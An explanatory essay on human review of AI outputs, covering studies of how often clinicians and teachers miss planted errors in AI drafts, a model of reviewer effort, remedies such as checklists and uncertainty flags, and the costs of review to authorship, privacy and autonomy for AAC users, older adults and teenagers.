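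According to the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors (65 to 75 per cent) failed to deal adequately with any given error. Only five caught the ketoacidosis, and only one corrected all four drafts. Between 35 and 45 per cent sent the faulty drafts unedited, and roughly another 30 per cent edited a faulty draft but left the error in. Many edits in a log are therefore weak evidence that reviewers are finding the errors.

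A service cannot measure its reviewers' performance by asking them. In a survey after the task, 90 per cent of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75 per cent believed the drafts were safe to use. Only one doctor had corrected every error, so at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had just sent a faulty reply.

The study is small. If 13 of 20 doctors miss an error, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 43 to 82 per cent, and four errors cannot represent every kind of error in a draft. The doctors also knew that no real patient was involved, which may have made them less careful. But more than one draft in five was faulty, so they had more reason to stay alert than someone reviewing drafts from a more reliable system.

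### How many faults reach the user

The number of faults that reach the user depends on the model and the reviewer together:

share of outputs that reach the user with a fault = fault rate × miss rate

*The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 study at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. The researchers used GPT-4 to write 100 questions from imaginary cancer patients and draft a reply to each. Six radiation oncologists answered the questions themselves, then edited the drafts and rated them. In 11 of 156 ratings (7.1 per cent), the doctor thought the draft posed a risk of severe harm. Most of these drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was.

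At that rate, 1,000 drafts would include about 70 unsafe ones. If reviewers missed 65 per cent of them, as in the better results from Biro's study, about 45 would reach patients. If they missed 75 per cent, about 53 would.

This calculation is only illustrative. The 7.1 per cent is a share of ratings, not of drafts, and two doctors could disagree about the same draft. The result also depends on what counts as unsafe. According to Mass General Brigham's own summary, the doctors rated the drafts safe in 82.1 per cent of cases, so in almost 18 per cent they did not. By that stricter standard, between 116 and 134 faulty drafts would get through for every 1,000 reviewed. The miss rate comes from doctors in a different specialty, who were looking for errors that researchers had chosen. Multiplying the two rates assumes that oncologists would miss the dangerous drafts as often as Biro's doctors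 missed the planted errors, which nobody has tested.

The fault rate is also out of date. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 patient messages without knowing where the replies came from. Drafts from Epic, a widely used records system, averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality. Drafts from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the hospital had set up itself, averaged 4.27 and 4.39, and the clinicians expected them to need less editing. The study did not establish how many drafts were unsafe, and both models are already well behind current ones.

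Better AI models may reduce the number of faults in drafts by more than they reduce the number that reach users, because reviewers may check less. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives this from a mathematical model in which checking is a search. If a draft contains a fault, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. The reviewer keeps checking as long as the expected benefit is worth the time.

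In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and a missed fault costs someone 600 minutes later. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85 per cent, of the drafts are faulty. For three fault rates, the model gives these results:

| Faulty drafts | Minutes spent checking each draft | Miss rate | Faults that get through per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 10.6 | 12% | 8.5 |
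| 2% | 4.3 | 42% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 100% | 5 |

When the fault rate falls from 7 to 2 per cent, the reviewer saves six minutes a draft but the user is no safer. Fewer faults reach the user only once the fault rate is so low that checking is no longer worthwhile. If a missed fault did ten times as much harm, as it might to someone who cannot recover from it, checking would be worthwhile down to a fault rate of about 0.08 per cent.

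The model also shows why overconfidence is dangerous. Suppose 7 per cent of drafts are faulty but the reviewer believes only 0.7 per cent are, which is below the threshold for checking. The reviewer then doesn't check, and all 70 faulty drafts in 1,000 get through. Lijo tested a similar mistake on an AI reviewer. When given an error rate for the drafting model that was a tenth of the true one, the reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. People are unlikely to follow the formula so closely, but the doctors in Biro's study also trusted their drafts too much.

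### Why reviewers miss faults

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. People may follow wrong advice or overlook a problem because the machine did not point it out.

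*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan that measured the effect of wrong advice from a language model. In the trial, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70 per cent of the doctors consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

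Doctors who were offered sound advice averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice averaged 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If these averages cover all six cases, the flawed advice probably lowered scores by more than that in the three cases it concerned.

Teachers also tend to defer to AI. In a randomised experiment, 1,300 teachers reviewed identical student work with a deliberately wrong grade, labelled as coming from either AI or another teacher. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that the "grading fairness gap" was 22 per cent larger when a harsh grade carried the AI label. EducationHQ adds that teachers who considered themselves confident with technology were among the least likely to challenge such a grade, so a school's keenest AI user may be a poor choice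 of reviewer.

Trust in machines cannot fully explain why reviewers keep so much of an AI draft. In the Mass General Brigham study, the oncologists' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. The edited replies were also much closer in content to the drafts than to the doctors' own replies. But the doctors did not know who had written the drafts, and in 31 per cent of cases they thought a human had. Some of the effect may come from starting with a finished text. The doctors may also have kept some of the extra material because they thought it would help the patient.

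#### Rare faults and fluent text

An experiment with 2,784 people gives some reason to doubt Biro and colleagues' suggestion that their doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked participants to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand but presented them as AI suggestions. Some participants saw three correct suggestions first and others saw three wrong ones, but this made no meaningful difference to how well they checked the next seven. Ten suggestions may be too few for anyone to become complacent, though, and a carer might review drafts every day for a year.

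Fluent writing may also hide errors from reviewers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this a plausible concern but found no study that tested it directly. A teacher interviewed for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) said that AI can give incorrect content a polished structure, and that a teacher without subject knowledge would pass that content on.

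#### Omissions

Two of Biro's four errors were omissions, which are as easy to overlook in a reply as in a vocabulary list. Language models often leave out questions. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with replies written by clinicians at Dartmouth Health in New Hampshire. About 36 per cent of the clinicians' replies asked about symptoms, compared with 2 per cent of the drafts from models given no special guidance.

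Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote that she felt constantly sick. The AI draft suggested that the medicine might require some changes to her diet, while a physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer might have needed to replace the draft even if every sentence in it was true.

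However, Biro's doctors missed the wrong drug name and the outdated vaccine advice about as often as the two omissions, while Beck's participants caught 82 per cent of spelling mistakes such as swapped digits. The difference may be due to the task. Beck's participants answered one question, "Is this correct?", with the table that contained the answer on the same screen, while Biro's doctors had to judge a whole message and decide what to check.

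#### Time, effort and missing context

Reviewers miss more errors when they hurry. If finding an error in a short message takes ten seconds on average, then by Lijo's formula a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each message will miss 14 per cent of the errors, and one who spends ten seconds will miss 37 per cent.

Reviewers may also let errors pass to avoid the work of correcting them. Beck and colleagues required some participants to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. Those participants rejected fewer wrong suggestions, but also fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower. A carer who has to redraw each rejected symbol has a much stronger reason to let errors pass than someone who only has to type a figure.

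More time does not help if the reviewer lacks the information. In Beck's experiment, people caught only 31 per cent of the errors that required them to understand the rules for reporting emissions. Because he had the prescribed textbook, one of the interviewed teachers could tell that only three or four of the twelve test questions he had generated matched it.

Missing context also affects the model. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* describes drafts from a system that had access to a patient's list of medications but not the notes from earlier visits. In 52 of 139 drafts on general matters, the assessors criticised how the draft gathered information. A reviewer with access to the notes must open them to fill that gap.

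### Unused drafts and heavy editing

Reviewers in real clinics often ignore AI-drafted replies rather than defer to them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined 23 studies and found that clinicians in live pilots used no more than 20 per cent of drafts on average. In one pilot, they used only 2.6 per cent with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 35 studies of drafted replies and reported that almost all drafts in live pilots needed edits.

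*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the audit logs of 75 healthcare professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024. The professionals used 19.4 per cent of the drafts, and use rose from 12 to 20 per cent as the hospital system improved its instructions to the model. But the model drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 per cent that nobody answered, so an unused draft may mean either that a professional judged it inadequate or that nobody intended to reply.

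Heavy editing is just as hard to interpret. Seegmiller and colleagues estimated that the best models would reduce a clinician's edits by 25 to 26 per cent compared with writing a reply from scratch. Using another clinician's reply as the draft reduced them by only 24 per cent, so much of the editing would reflect differences between clinicians rather than faults in the drafts. The researchers estimated the edits with software that compared drafts with finished replies. They did not watch anyone review a draft, so the study cannot show how often reviewers would catch a dangerous one.

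In a survey of British general practitioners, *Ambient AI in primary care*, 41 per cent of those who used AI to write up consultations said they corrected nearly all of the notes. About 44 per cent said they found errors in 10 to 30 per cent of the notes. These answers show that many doctors check the notes, but they exclude any errors the doctors missed.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which software did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot from those of doctors who did not. This is further evidence against automatic deference, because the notes should have looked different if the doctors had simply copied the chatbot's assessments. The comparison does not show what the doctors would have done when the chatbot was wrong.

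These findings are compatible, because doctors can reject most drafts and still check the rest poorly. Suppose doctors use one draft in five and choose without noticing which are faulty. Of 70 unsafe drafts in 1,000, they would use 14, and at Biro's miss rates nine to eleven of those would reach patients. Low use would therefore stop 56 unsafe drafts, while checking would stop only three to five. This protection would largely disappear if drafts improved enough to persuade doctors to use most of them. It also depends on the reviewer being able to produce a good replacement unaided. A doctor can write a good reply in two sentences, but a parent who cannot draw has no easy alternative to a generated symbol.

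### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Danielle Bitterman, the corresponding author on the Mass General Brigham study, has called for training clinicians to supervise AI output. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had already had 20 hours of training in what language models can do and how to evaluate their answers critically, but flawed advice still lowered their scores. The training may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

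Knowledge of the subject seems to offer more protection. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. The most experienced readers did better but still very poorly, falling from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small experiment with 20 residents, also found less automation bias among those with more radiology training. Carers' training should therefore probably spend less time on how AI works and more on the faults that matter for the person being cared for, such as an answer that assumes he remembers his last dose.

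A service can plant errors in its own review queue, as Biro and colleagues did in theirs, and count how many its reviewers catch. This is the most direct way to measure a detection rate. With 100 planted errors, the result would be accurate to within about ten percentage points. Before the output goes to the user, the software must remove any planted error that the reviewer missed. Planted errors may not make reviewers more careful. Beck's participants did not improve after three wrong suggestions in a row, though telling reviewers exactly what they missed might work better.

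Checklists might help reviewers notice what a draft leaves out. A checklist for medical replies could include the question "Does this person need to see someone today?", which is directly relevant to the blood clot and the ketoacidosis. Beck's screens listed the reporting rules at the bottom, but people still missed most of the errors that broke them. Requiring reviewers to answer each checklist question before approving a draft might work better, but neither Biro nor Beck tested this.

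A randomised trial supports highlighting uncertain outputs (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*). Seventy-two doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of them. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, and a traffic light with an accuracy rating for each recommendation, averaged from three different language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

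The trial did not test the two warnings separately, so the traffic light may not explain all of the improvement. Using other models to produce the rating was sensible, because a model often gives a wrong answer with no sign of uncertainty. But a green light on a faulty output could make a reviewer even less careful, and a false warning can lead a reviewer to reject a sound output. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), software flagged possible faults in AI-generated video advertisements. Reviewers accepted 75 per cent of its findings about the product, although only 46 per cent of them matched the judgements of people who could not see the flags.

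Explanations are a less dependable kind of warning. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* suggests that they help when they make an answer easy to verify. A link to the pill dispenser's log would probably help the daughter more than a paragraph explaining why the chatbot recommends that her father take his tablet.

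A second reader would catch some of the errors the first misses, and Biro's results allow a rough estimate of how many. If 13 of 20 doctors miss an error, the chance that two doctors picked at random both miss it is 13/20 × 12/19, or 41 per cent. If 15 miss it, the chance is 55 per cent. With two independent readers, between 29 and 39 of the 70 unsafe drafts would get through, compared with 45 to 53 with one.

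This estimate assumes that the second reader does not know what the first decided. If the second reader sees an approved draft, the approval may sway them as an AI's confident tone would. Two readers also reject more good outputs than one. If each wrongly objects to 10 per cent of good outputs, as the experts in *EduPanel* did, and either can block an output, together they could block up to 20 per cent. A second reader also doubles the staff time, which is easier to justify for a shared symbol library than for a live chat.

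Reviewers can also decide on their own answer before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. The Mass General Brigham study suggests that the benefit is limited. Its doctors wrote their own replies in the first stage but still stayed close to GPT-4's drafts when they edited them in the second, though they may not have had their earlier replies in front of them. A review screen could show the reviewer's answer beside the draft and mark where the two conflict.

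Writing a full reply before seeing the AI's draft would use up most of the time the draft is supposed to save. A few words on the most important point, such as how urgent the problem is, may be enough. When the man asks about his tablet, his daughter could type "had it at six" before she sees the chatbot's answer. If the answer tells him to take one now, she can see that it contradicts her note.

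## What review costs the user in authorship, privacy and autonomy

Even a reviewer who caught every error could leave the user worse off. Suppose the husband of the woman with ALS checks the phrases her device suggests before she sees them. A visitor asks how she is, and the model suggests "I'm fine, thank you", "I'm in pain today" and "Please don't stay long". He removes the third because it sounds rude. She can still spell it out, but by the time she finishes, the visitor has sat down and started a story. She may still choose every word the device speaks, but her husband has made one message much harder to send than the others.

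Partners had some of this power before AI. In their 2025 paper on authorship, Griffiths and colleagues point out that many communication aids depend on words and phrases that a designer or supporter has stored in advance. But a user can look through a stored board, notice that a phrase is missing and ask for it. If a model generates new suggestions for each remark and a husband filters them, his wife never learns that "Please don't stay long" was one of them.

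How much a user loses depends on the conversation. Ordering a coffee is predictable, so a few approved phrases may be enough. According to Griffiths and colleagues, most communication devices are best suited to such exchanges, but users also want to tell stories, show their personality and talk with friends. Users lose more to filtering in those conversations, because nobody can list in advance what they will want to say.

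### Facilitated communication as a warning

Griffiths and colleagues assess AI in communication aids using casuistry, a method that judges a new case by comparing it with an older one that people have already judged. Their older case is facilitated communication, in which a helper, called a facilitator, supports the hand, wrist, elbow or shoulder of a disabled person who is pointing at letters or pictures. Supporters of the technique believe it reveals reading and writing skills that nobody had noticed.

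*Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014), a systematic review for the International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication, judges the technique by who writes the messages. Researchers can test this, for example, by showing the disabled person a picture of a key and the facilitator a picture of a cup, without letting either see the other's picture, and then asking the disabled person to type what they saw. If the answer is "key", the disabled person wrote it, but if it is "cup", the facilitator did, perhaps without realising. In blinded tests, the messages were overwhelmingly the facilitators' own.

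Watching ordinary conversations cannot show who wrote a facilitated message, because a facilitator who has known someone for years can give plausible answers about that person's life. Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues, in *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*, screened 134 papers. Eighteen met their criteria, and none of those tested authorship. Three analysed facilitated messages without first checking who had written them. The evidence against the technique therefore comes from experiments published between 1993 and 2014.

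ASHA's *Facilitated Communication*, a 2018 position statement, tells therapists not to use the technique and not to treat its messages as the disabled person's own. It links the technique to false allegations of sexual abuse and to delays in getting effective help. Everyone on the committee that produced the statement also co-wrote the review by Hemsley and colleagues, so the two are not independent judgements, but both draw on experiments by other researchers in several countries.

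ASHA's *Rapid Prompting Method* extends the warning to newer methods such as Spelling to Communicate, in which a person also depends on a facilitator to produce a message. The National Autism Center calls such methods modern versions of facilitated communication.

The Autistic Self Advocacy Network opposes ASHA's statements, objecting that ASHA presumes every message from users of these methods to be someone else's and did not work with self-advocates on the statements. The objection does not explain away the test results, but there is a real danger that people who can write their own messages will not be believed, and they too would lose their voice. AI could spread that disbelief to people who have never had a facilitator. Frisch and colleagues warn that listeners may wrongly conclude that the software, not the user, controls what a device says.

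The comparison between AI and a facilitator fits best when a device answers for the user. In the simulated chat about a pub crawl, ChatGPT acted as the facilitator. A carer who fills in a user's profile can also act as one, because the model then bases its answers on the carer's beliefs about the user. Griffiths and colleagues call this communication with "someone else's content". The husband would come closest to being a facilitator if his wife chose "Please don't stay long" and he changed it to "Stay as long as you like". The visitor would hear the changed message from her device and think it was hers.

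The comparison with facilitated communication fits badly when the user understands the options and makes the choice. The woman with ALS selects phrases with her eyes, without anyone guiding her gaze, and can refuse a sentence she does not mean. ASHA exempts independent typing from its statement on facilitated communication for a similar reason. Software can also record which words she typed, which the model added and which her husband changed, but there is no such record when a facilitator supports someone's hand. Griffiths and colleagues accept that AI need not turn every device into what they call "techno-FC". They also stress that people often work out a meaning together, so a message can be hers even if a partner helped with it.

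The husband's filter falls between these cases. He does not write his wife's messages, so a blinded test would identify her as the author of everything she says, but it would not detect what he has kept her from saying.

The same kind of test would still be useful for devices that generate whole sentences. Researchers could show the woman a short film that her husband knows nothing about and the software has no information on, then ask her to describe it using the device's suggestions. If her account matches the film, the content came from her, but if it is fluent and wrong, the model probably supplied it. They would need simple films and several attempts, since tiredness could also produce a wrong account.

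### Letting the user approve each message

A device can leave the decision with the user by offering several options and speaking none until she confirms one. Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2022) recommend this in *Context-Aware Abbreviation Expansion Using Large Language Models* for a system they designed for people who type with their eyes. The user types the first letter of each word, and the model uses the conversation so far to propose up to five full sentences. For "It is playing in the backyard" she types "iipitb", six keystrokes instead of 29.

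Confirmation works well when the right sentence is on the list. In tests on written dialogues, the best models listed the exact sentence for 48 to 77 per cent of short replies to an opening remark, depending on the set of dialogues. Current models would probably do better. When the sentence is missing, the user may have to type it in full, which brings the total to 35 keystrokes, more than if she had ignored the system. Typing those six words takes about 40 seconds at the eight to ten words a minute that Cai and colleagues give for eye typing.

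Many of the wrong options were near misses, such as "yes" for "yeah", and a tired user might well accept one. Cai and colleagues consider this a subtler risk than a wrong message about someone's health. The content is right, but the speaker loses some of her own way of talking. The model also tended to replace unusual names with more common ones, an error a listener is more likely to notice.

Frisch and colleagues cite research in which AAC users valued the quality of their device's voice and a regional accent as ways of keeping a social presence. They also report that users want control over whom they talk to and how. A user may need exact words for a doctor but be content with the gist for a friend, so what counts as accurate depends on the occasion.

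*Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC* (Mao, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar from people with aphasia. One man did not want to stop at "I am good" when he had more to say. But participants welcomed some kinds of correction. One woman felt guilty about mistakes such as saying Monday when she meant to arrange a meeting for Wednesday. When she cannot find a word, her husband asks questions such as "Do you mean chicken?" He could likewise ask "Do you mean Wednesday?" and leave the answer to her. A partner who softened her tone, however, would be changing something she had not got wrong.

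A user can approve only what she can understand. Of the 11 people with aphasia in the study by Mao and colleagues, four said they could read only a few words or some phrases. Three of those four could follow at least complete sentences by ear. A device that played the options through an earphone would let those three choose, whereas a written list might not.

Checking also takes effort that some users cannot spare. Frisch and colleagues note that someone who controls a device with a single switch may have to press it several times to make one selection. They expect users to accept more long predictions when tired. If so, a tired user's confirmation is weaker evidence of what they meant.

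They suggest that users could look back through their own logs and rate how accurate each AI-assisted message was and how much control they had kept. The ratings could show which kinds of suggestions a user regrets accepting, though only after the messages had been sent.

Young children may have no finished thought to compare with the options. Griffiths and colleagues distinguish the extra time a child needs to get words out from the extra experience she needs to work out what she thinks. They describe a therapist who asked a child about a personal photograph. The child answered with single words on her device ("nervous", "me" and "Mom"), while the therapist wrote them down and asked more questions.

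A model could have turned "nervous" into a polished sentence, and the child might have accepted it. She would then have missed practice in deciding what she felt and putting it into words. In such a conversation, a partner probably helps more by asking the next question than by approving a sentence.

If a partner edits a user's messages, the user should see each change and be able to undo it. If a husband objects to his wife's message "Please don't stay long", the device could mark his objection instead of deleting the message, and still let her speak it with one selection. It is less clear whether the visitor should see his edits too. Showing them would make clear whose words the device is speaking, but it might also reinforce the assumption that other people speak for her. She should decide whether visitors see the edits, and she may want a different rule for her doctor than for her friends.

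### Advice the user may not act on alone

Someone who reviews advice can protect the user from harm but may also take over a decision the user could have made. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, studied 45 people aged 60 or over with cognitive impairment. They interviewed 31 directly and learned about the other 14 from relatives and doctors. The participants used medical assistants, health apps, memory training and companion chatbots, and some of these systems involved another person in decisions.

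One man, aged 70, received an answer with instructions to show it to his daughter and not decide by himself. He handed her his phone, and she told him what to do. Another man tried to change a reminder's time, but the app required his family's confirmation and would not continue until it recognised a second person's face. A third objected to consulting his family about things he could decide himself. "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity," he told the researchers. All three men had mild impairment.

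The daughter read the answer, so she might have found a mistake in it. The face check confirmed only that a second person was present, so a relative could pass it without thinking about the new time. A service could have let the man change his own reminder and told the family afterwards.

Almost all participants with mild impairment, and many with moderate impairment, described some conflict between safety and independence. One woman said the accessibility features had become barriers themselves, because tasks she could once finish alone now took more steps and involved other people. Meng and colleagues conclude that protective features support people with severe impairment but can restrict those with mild impairment.

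The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is stronger. People with mild impairment spoke for themselves, while relatives or doctors spoke for all 11 people with severe impairment. One caregiver said that a woman does whatever she is told and shows no sign of finding it troublesome. Meng and colleagues take this to describe her behaviour, not her feelings. They warn that a person may stop complaining because she can no longer recognise or express a problem, because she expects less, or because a carer now does the difficult parts for her.

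One man with moderate impairment did favor protection. He said the limited information he gets would once have angered him but suits him now that he can feel himself slowing down. His account is stronger evidence than a caregiver's impression, but he is only one person. The study did not measure whether any safeguard prevented harm, so it is unclear how much safety the participants gained in return for the independence they gave up.

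The complaints about dignity reflect an older idea in disability ethics called the dignity of risk, which holds that people with cognitive disabilities should keep the chance to make choices and accept reasonable risks, even when someone else could remove the risk by deciding for them. The man with the reminder has a strong claim under this principle because a bad choice of time would probably inconvenience him for a day, and he can change it back.

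The principle gives much less support to letting the man with dementia take a second tablet. He has forgotten that he already took one, so he is not choosing to run a risk. When his daughter replaces the chatbot's answer with "You had it at six", she gives him the fact he is missing. If he knew his doctor's advice about salt and wanted salty food anyway, she would need a much better reason to step in.

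A person whose memory is failing can also decide about review in advance, while still able to weigh the arrangement. A man might agree, for example, that his daughter will check only the AI's answers about medicines. Meng and colleagues recommend oversight that users can see and negotiate. Users would learn why a check applies, mark the decisions they consider their own, and say how much they want carers involved.

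They also suggest that software could relax oversight when a user consistently shows sound judgement in low-stakes decisions. It might detect confusion or fatigue from signs such as slower responses. To restrict the man less, the software would have to watch him more closely. Regular conversations between him, his daughter and his doctor would pick up changes more slowly but would not need this monitoring.

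An advance agreement can also go out of date. If the man later resents his daughter's checks, she should reconsider the arrangement even if he cannot explain why. The caregivers' accounts show how easily other people can mistake silence for consent.

### What the reviewer finds out

A reviewer usually has to read a conversation to check it. One man in the study by Meng and colleagues said he did not dare "to say everything" to an app because it had told him it was recording. A user who expects a relative to read the chat has a stronger reason to hold back. She may keep quiet about a sexual relationship, about the way a carer washes her, or about abuse by that relative.

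Review by a partner is most dangerous when the partner is abusing the user. If the woman with ALS tries to tell a nurse that her husband hurts her, he could block the message and would know she had tried. The history of facilitated communication shows the opposite danger, an accusation that the disabled person never made. The nurse can guard against both by seeing the woman without her husband, switching off the model's suggestions and asking an open question that the woman answers by spelling out the words herself.

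Some kinds of review expose almost nothing private about the user. In *SET-PAiREd*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2025) worked with 20 families with children aged three to five. A language model wrote learning material for picture books, and parents could read and revise it before a robot used it with the child. The parents were checking text about a book, not anything the child had confided to the model.

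A teenager's chats with an AI companion are far more revealing. Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026), in *What Parents Can See*, compared 1,489 posts about such chatbots from teenagers' forums on Reddit with 139 from parents' forums. The two groups described very different things:

| Theme | Teenagers' posts | Parents' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Use for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Romantic or sexual use | 25% | 36% |
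| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment and dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |

Berkane and colleagues attribute the pattern to what parents can easily notice. A parent can notice hours of late-night use without reading anything, and sexual messages stand out in the log. A teenager's complaints about a fight with a friend show neither sign, because they look like any other conversation. If this explanation is right, a parent who reads every message intrudes on a great deal of private emotion and may see nothing there that calls for action.

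Some teenagers might never have started their conversations with a chatbot if a parent had been reading. One began to question their sexual orientation during a roleplay. Another realised that what they had understood as bullying was sexual assault. A parent could have given the second teenager real help, so complete privacy also has a drawback.

These percentages do not measure how much a typical parent misses. The teenagers and parents came from different families, and a parent may be more likely to post after a shock than after an ordinary week. A language model also did most of the sorting, and it agreed only moderately with human coders on which posts described emotional support as a benefit.

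Many parents would still like to read everything. In *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues (2026) showed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 simulated exchanges, including one in which a child asked about climbing onto the roof to see the stars better. Twenty parents wanted an alert when software flagged something, 13 wanted full transcripts afterwards and eight wanted summaries; some wanted more than one of these. Parents of older children mentioned transcripts less often. Only a few parents raised the child's privacy, and some said that safety should come first.

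The researchers chose exchanges likely to worry some parents, which may have increased the demand for monitoring. They also did not ask any children. Still, they found that what parents wanted to see depended on their child's age and personality and hardly at all on what the child had asked. The topic matters a great deal to children, since few would mind a parent reading a question about fractions but many would mind a parent reading one about sex. Parents who set the controls themselves may not think to keep certain topics private, so the service would have to offer that option.

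Driscoll and colleagues propose that children should have privacy by default. A parent who wanted access would have to state a purpose, and the access would end after a set time. An alert would lead first to a short talk with the child. If the parent then needed to see more, the child would know, and the access would shrink again once the concern had passed. OpenAI's alerts to parents follow part of this plan, since they leave out the conversation.

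One reviewer can check a topic that is kept private from another. A service could send a fifteen-year-old's questions about sexuality to a trained moderator, who would involve the family only if there were signs of coercion or immediate danger. The woman with ALS could ask a friend to review messages about her marriage and leave messages about shopping to her husband. The friend knows less about her daily life and may miss faults that her husband would catch, but she may reasonably prefer that to having him read messages about their marriage.

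Messages on the most sensitive topics have to be private by default. If the woman must ask her husband to stop reading messages about how he treats her, he learns something from the request. His screen also should not show a gap where a private message was. Software that sorts messages by topic will sometimes send one to the wrong person, so she also needs to be able to make any message private from him before she writes it.

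### Consent and appeal

A user's consent answers many of these objections if she is free to refuse. Someone who depends on her husband for meals and washing may find it hard to tell him not to check her messages. A therapist or friend could ask her what she wants when he is out of the room. A user should be able to accept review for one purpose and refuse it for another, and to end it later without giving a reason. A young child cannot consent in this way, but a parent can still explain who reads what and listen when the child objects.

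Users also need a way to challenge a reviewer's decision, and how it works should depend on whose words are being reviewed. When the device speaks for the woman, she should be able to overrule her husband immediately, with a single selection, because his opinion of her manners gives him no authority over what she says.

Advice is different, because releasing the blocked answer could cause the harm the reviewer prevented. The man with dementia should not be able to bring back "take one now" by pressing a button, but he could have one that calls a pharmacist, who can look at both the chatbot's answer and his daughter's. A teenager who thinks a parent has kept access for too long could ask a school counsellor to help them agree on an end date.

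Some users will never appeal because they are tired, afraid or unaware that anything is missing. The device could therefore count how many messages a partner blocks or changes and report the number to the user and to a therapist she has chosen. If the husband blocks one message in ten, the therapist can ask her about it without reading any of them.

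## Deciding which outputs need review first

Review takes up a reviewer's time, keeps the user waiting and sometimes blocks an output that was fine. It should therefore go first to the outputs where it prevents the most harm for those costs. A simple rule compares the two sides. Review an output before use when

*p* · *d* · *n* · *H* > *C* + *W* + (1 − *p*) · *r* · *n* · *B*

The terms are:

- *p*, the fault rate: the chance that the output is faulty
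- *d*, the detection rate: the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer notices and adequately corrects
- *n*: the number of times people will use the output before anyone would otherwise correct it
- *H*: the average harm each time someone uses a faulty output
- *C*: the reviewer's time
- *W*: the cost to the user of waiting
- *r*, the false rejection rate: the share of good outputs that the reviewer blocks or spoils
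- *B*: the benefit lost, per use, when that happens

The left side is the harm that review is expected to prevent. On the right, the reviewer's time and the wait count once per output. A wrongly rejected output is lost for every later use, so *n* appears on the right too. The factor (1 − *p*) is included because only good outputs can be wrongly rejected.

The figures below are invented, and they all have to be in the same unit. It may help to think of one unit as a minute of the reviewer's time. A harm of 100 would then be worth spending 100 minutes to prevent.

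The rule accounts for vulnerability through *H*, which is an average over all uses of a faulty output. If a fluent reader notices half of the faults in time and ignores them, *H* is half as large for that reader as for someone who notices none.

Suppose one output in a hundred is faulty (*p* = 0.01), the reviewer catches half of the faults (*d* = 0.5), and each use of a faulty output does 100 units of harm. Reviewing costs 1 unit of time and 0.5 of waiting. The reviewer wrongly rejects 2 per cent of good outputs (*r* = 0.02), which loses 0.5 units per use. For an output that someone uses once, review prevents 0.01 × 0.5 × 1 × 100 = 0.5 units of harm. It costs 1 + 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.02 × 1 × 0.5, or about 1.51, so it is not worthwhile. Changing the number of uses or the harm changes the answer:

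| Output | Harm prevented | Cost of review | Review first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One use, *H* = 100 | 0.5 | 1.51 | No |
| 100 uses, *H* = 100 | 50 | 2.49 | Yes |
| One use, *H* = 1,000 | 5 | 1.51 | Yes |

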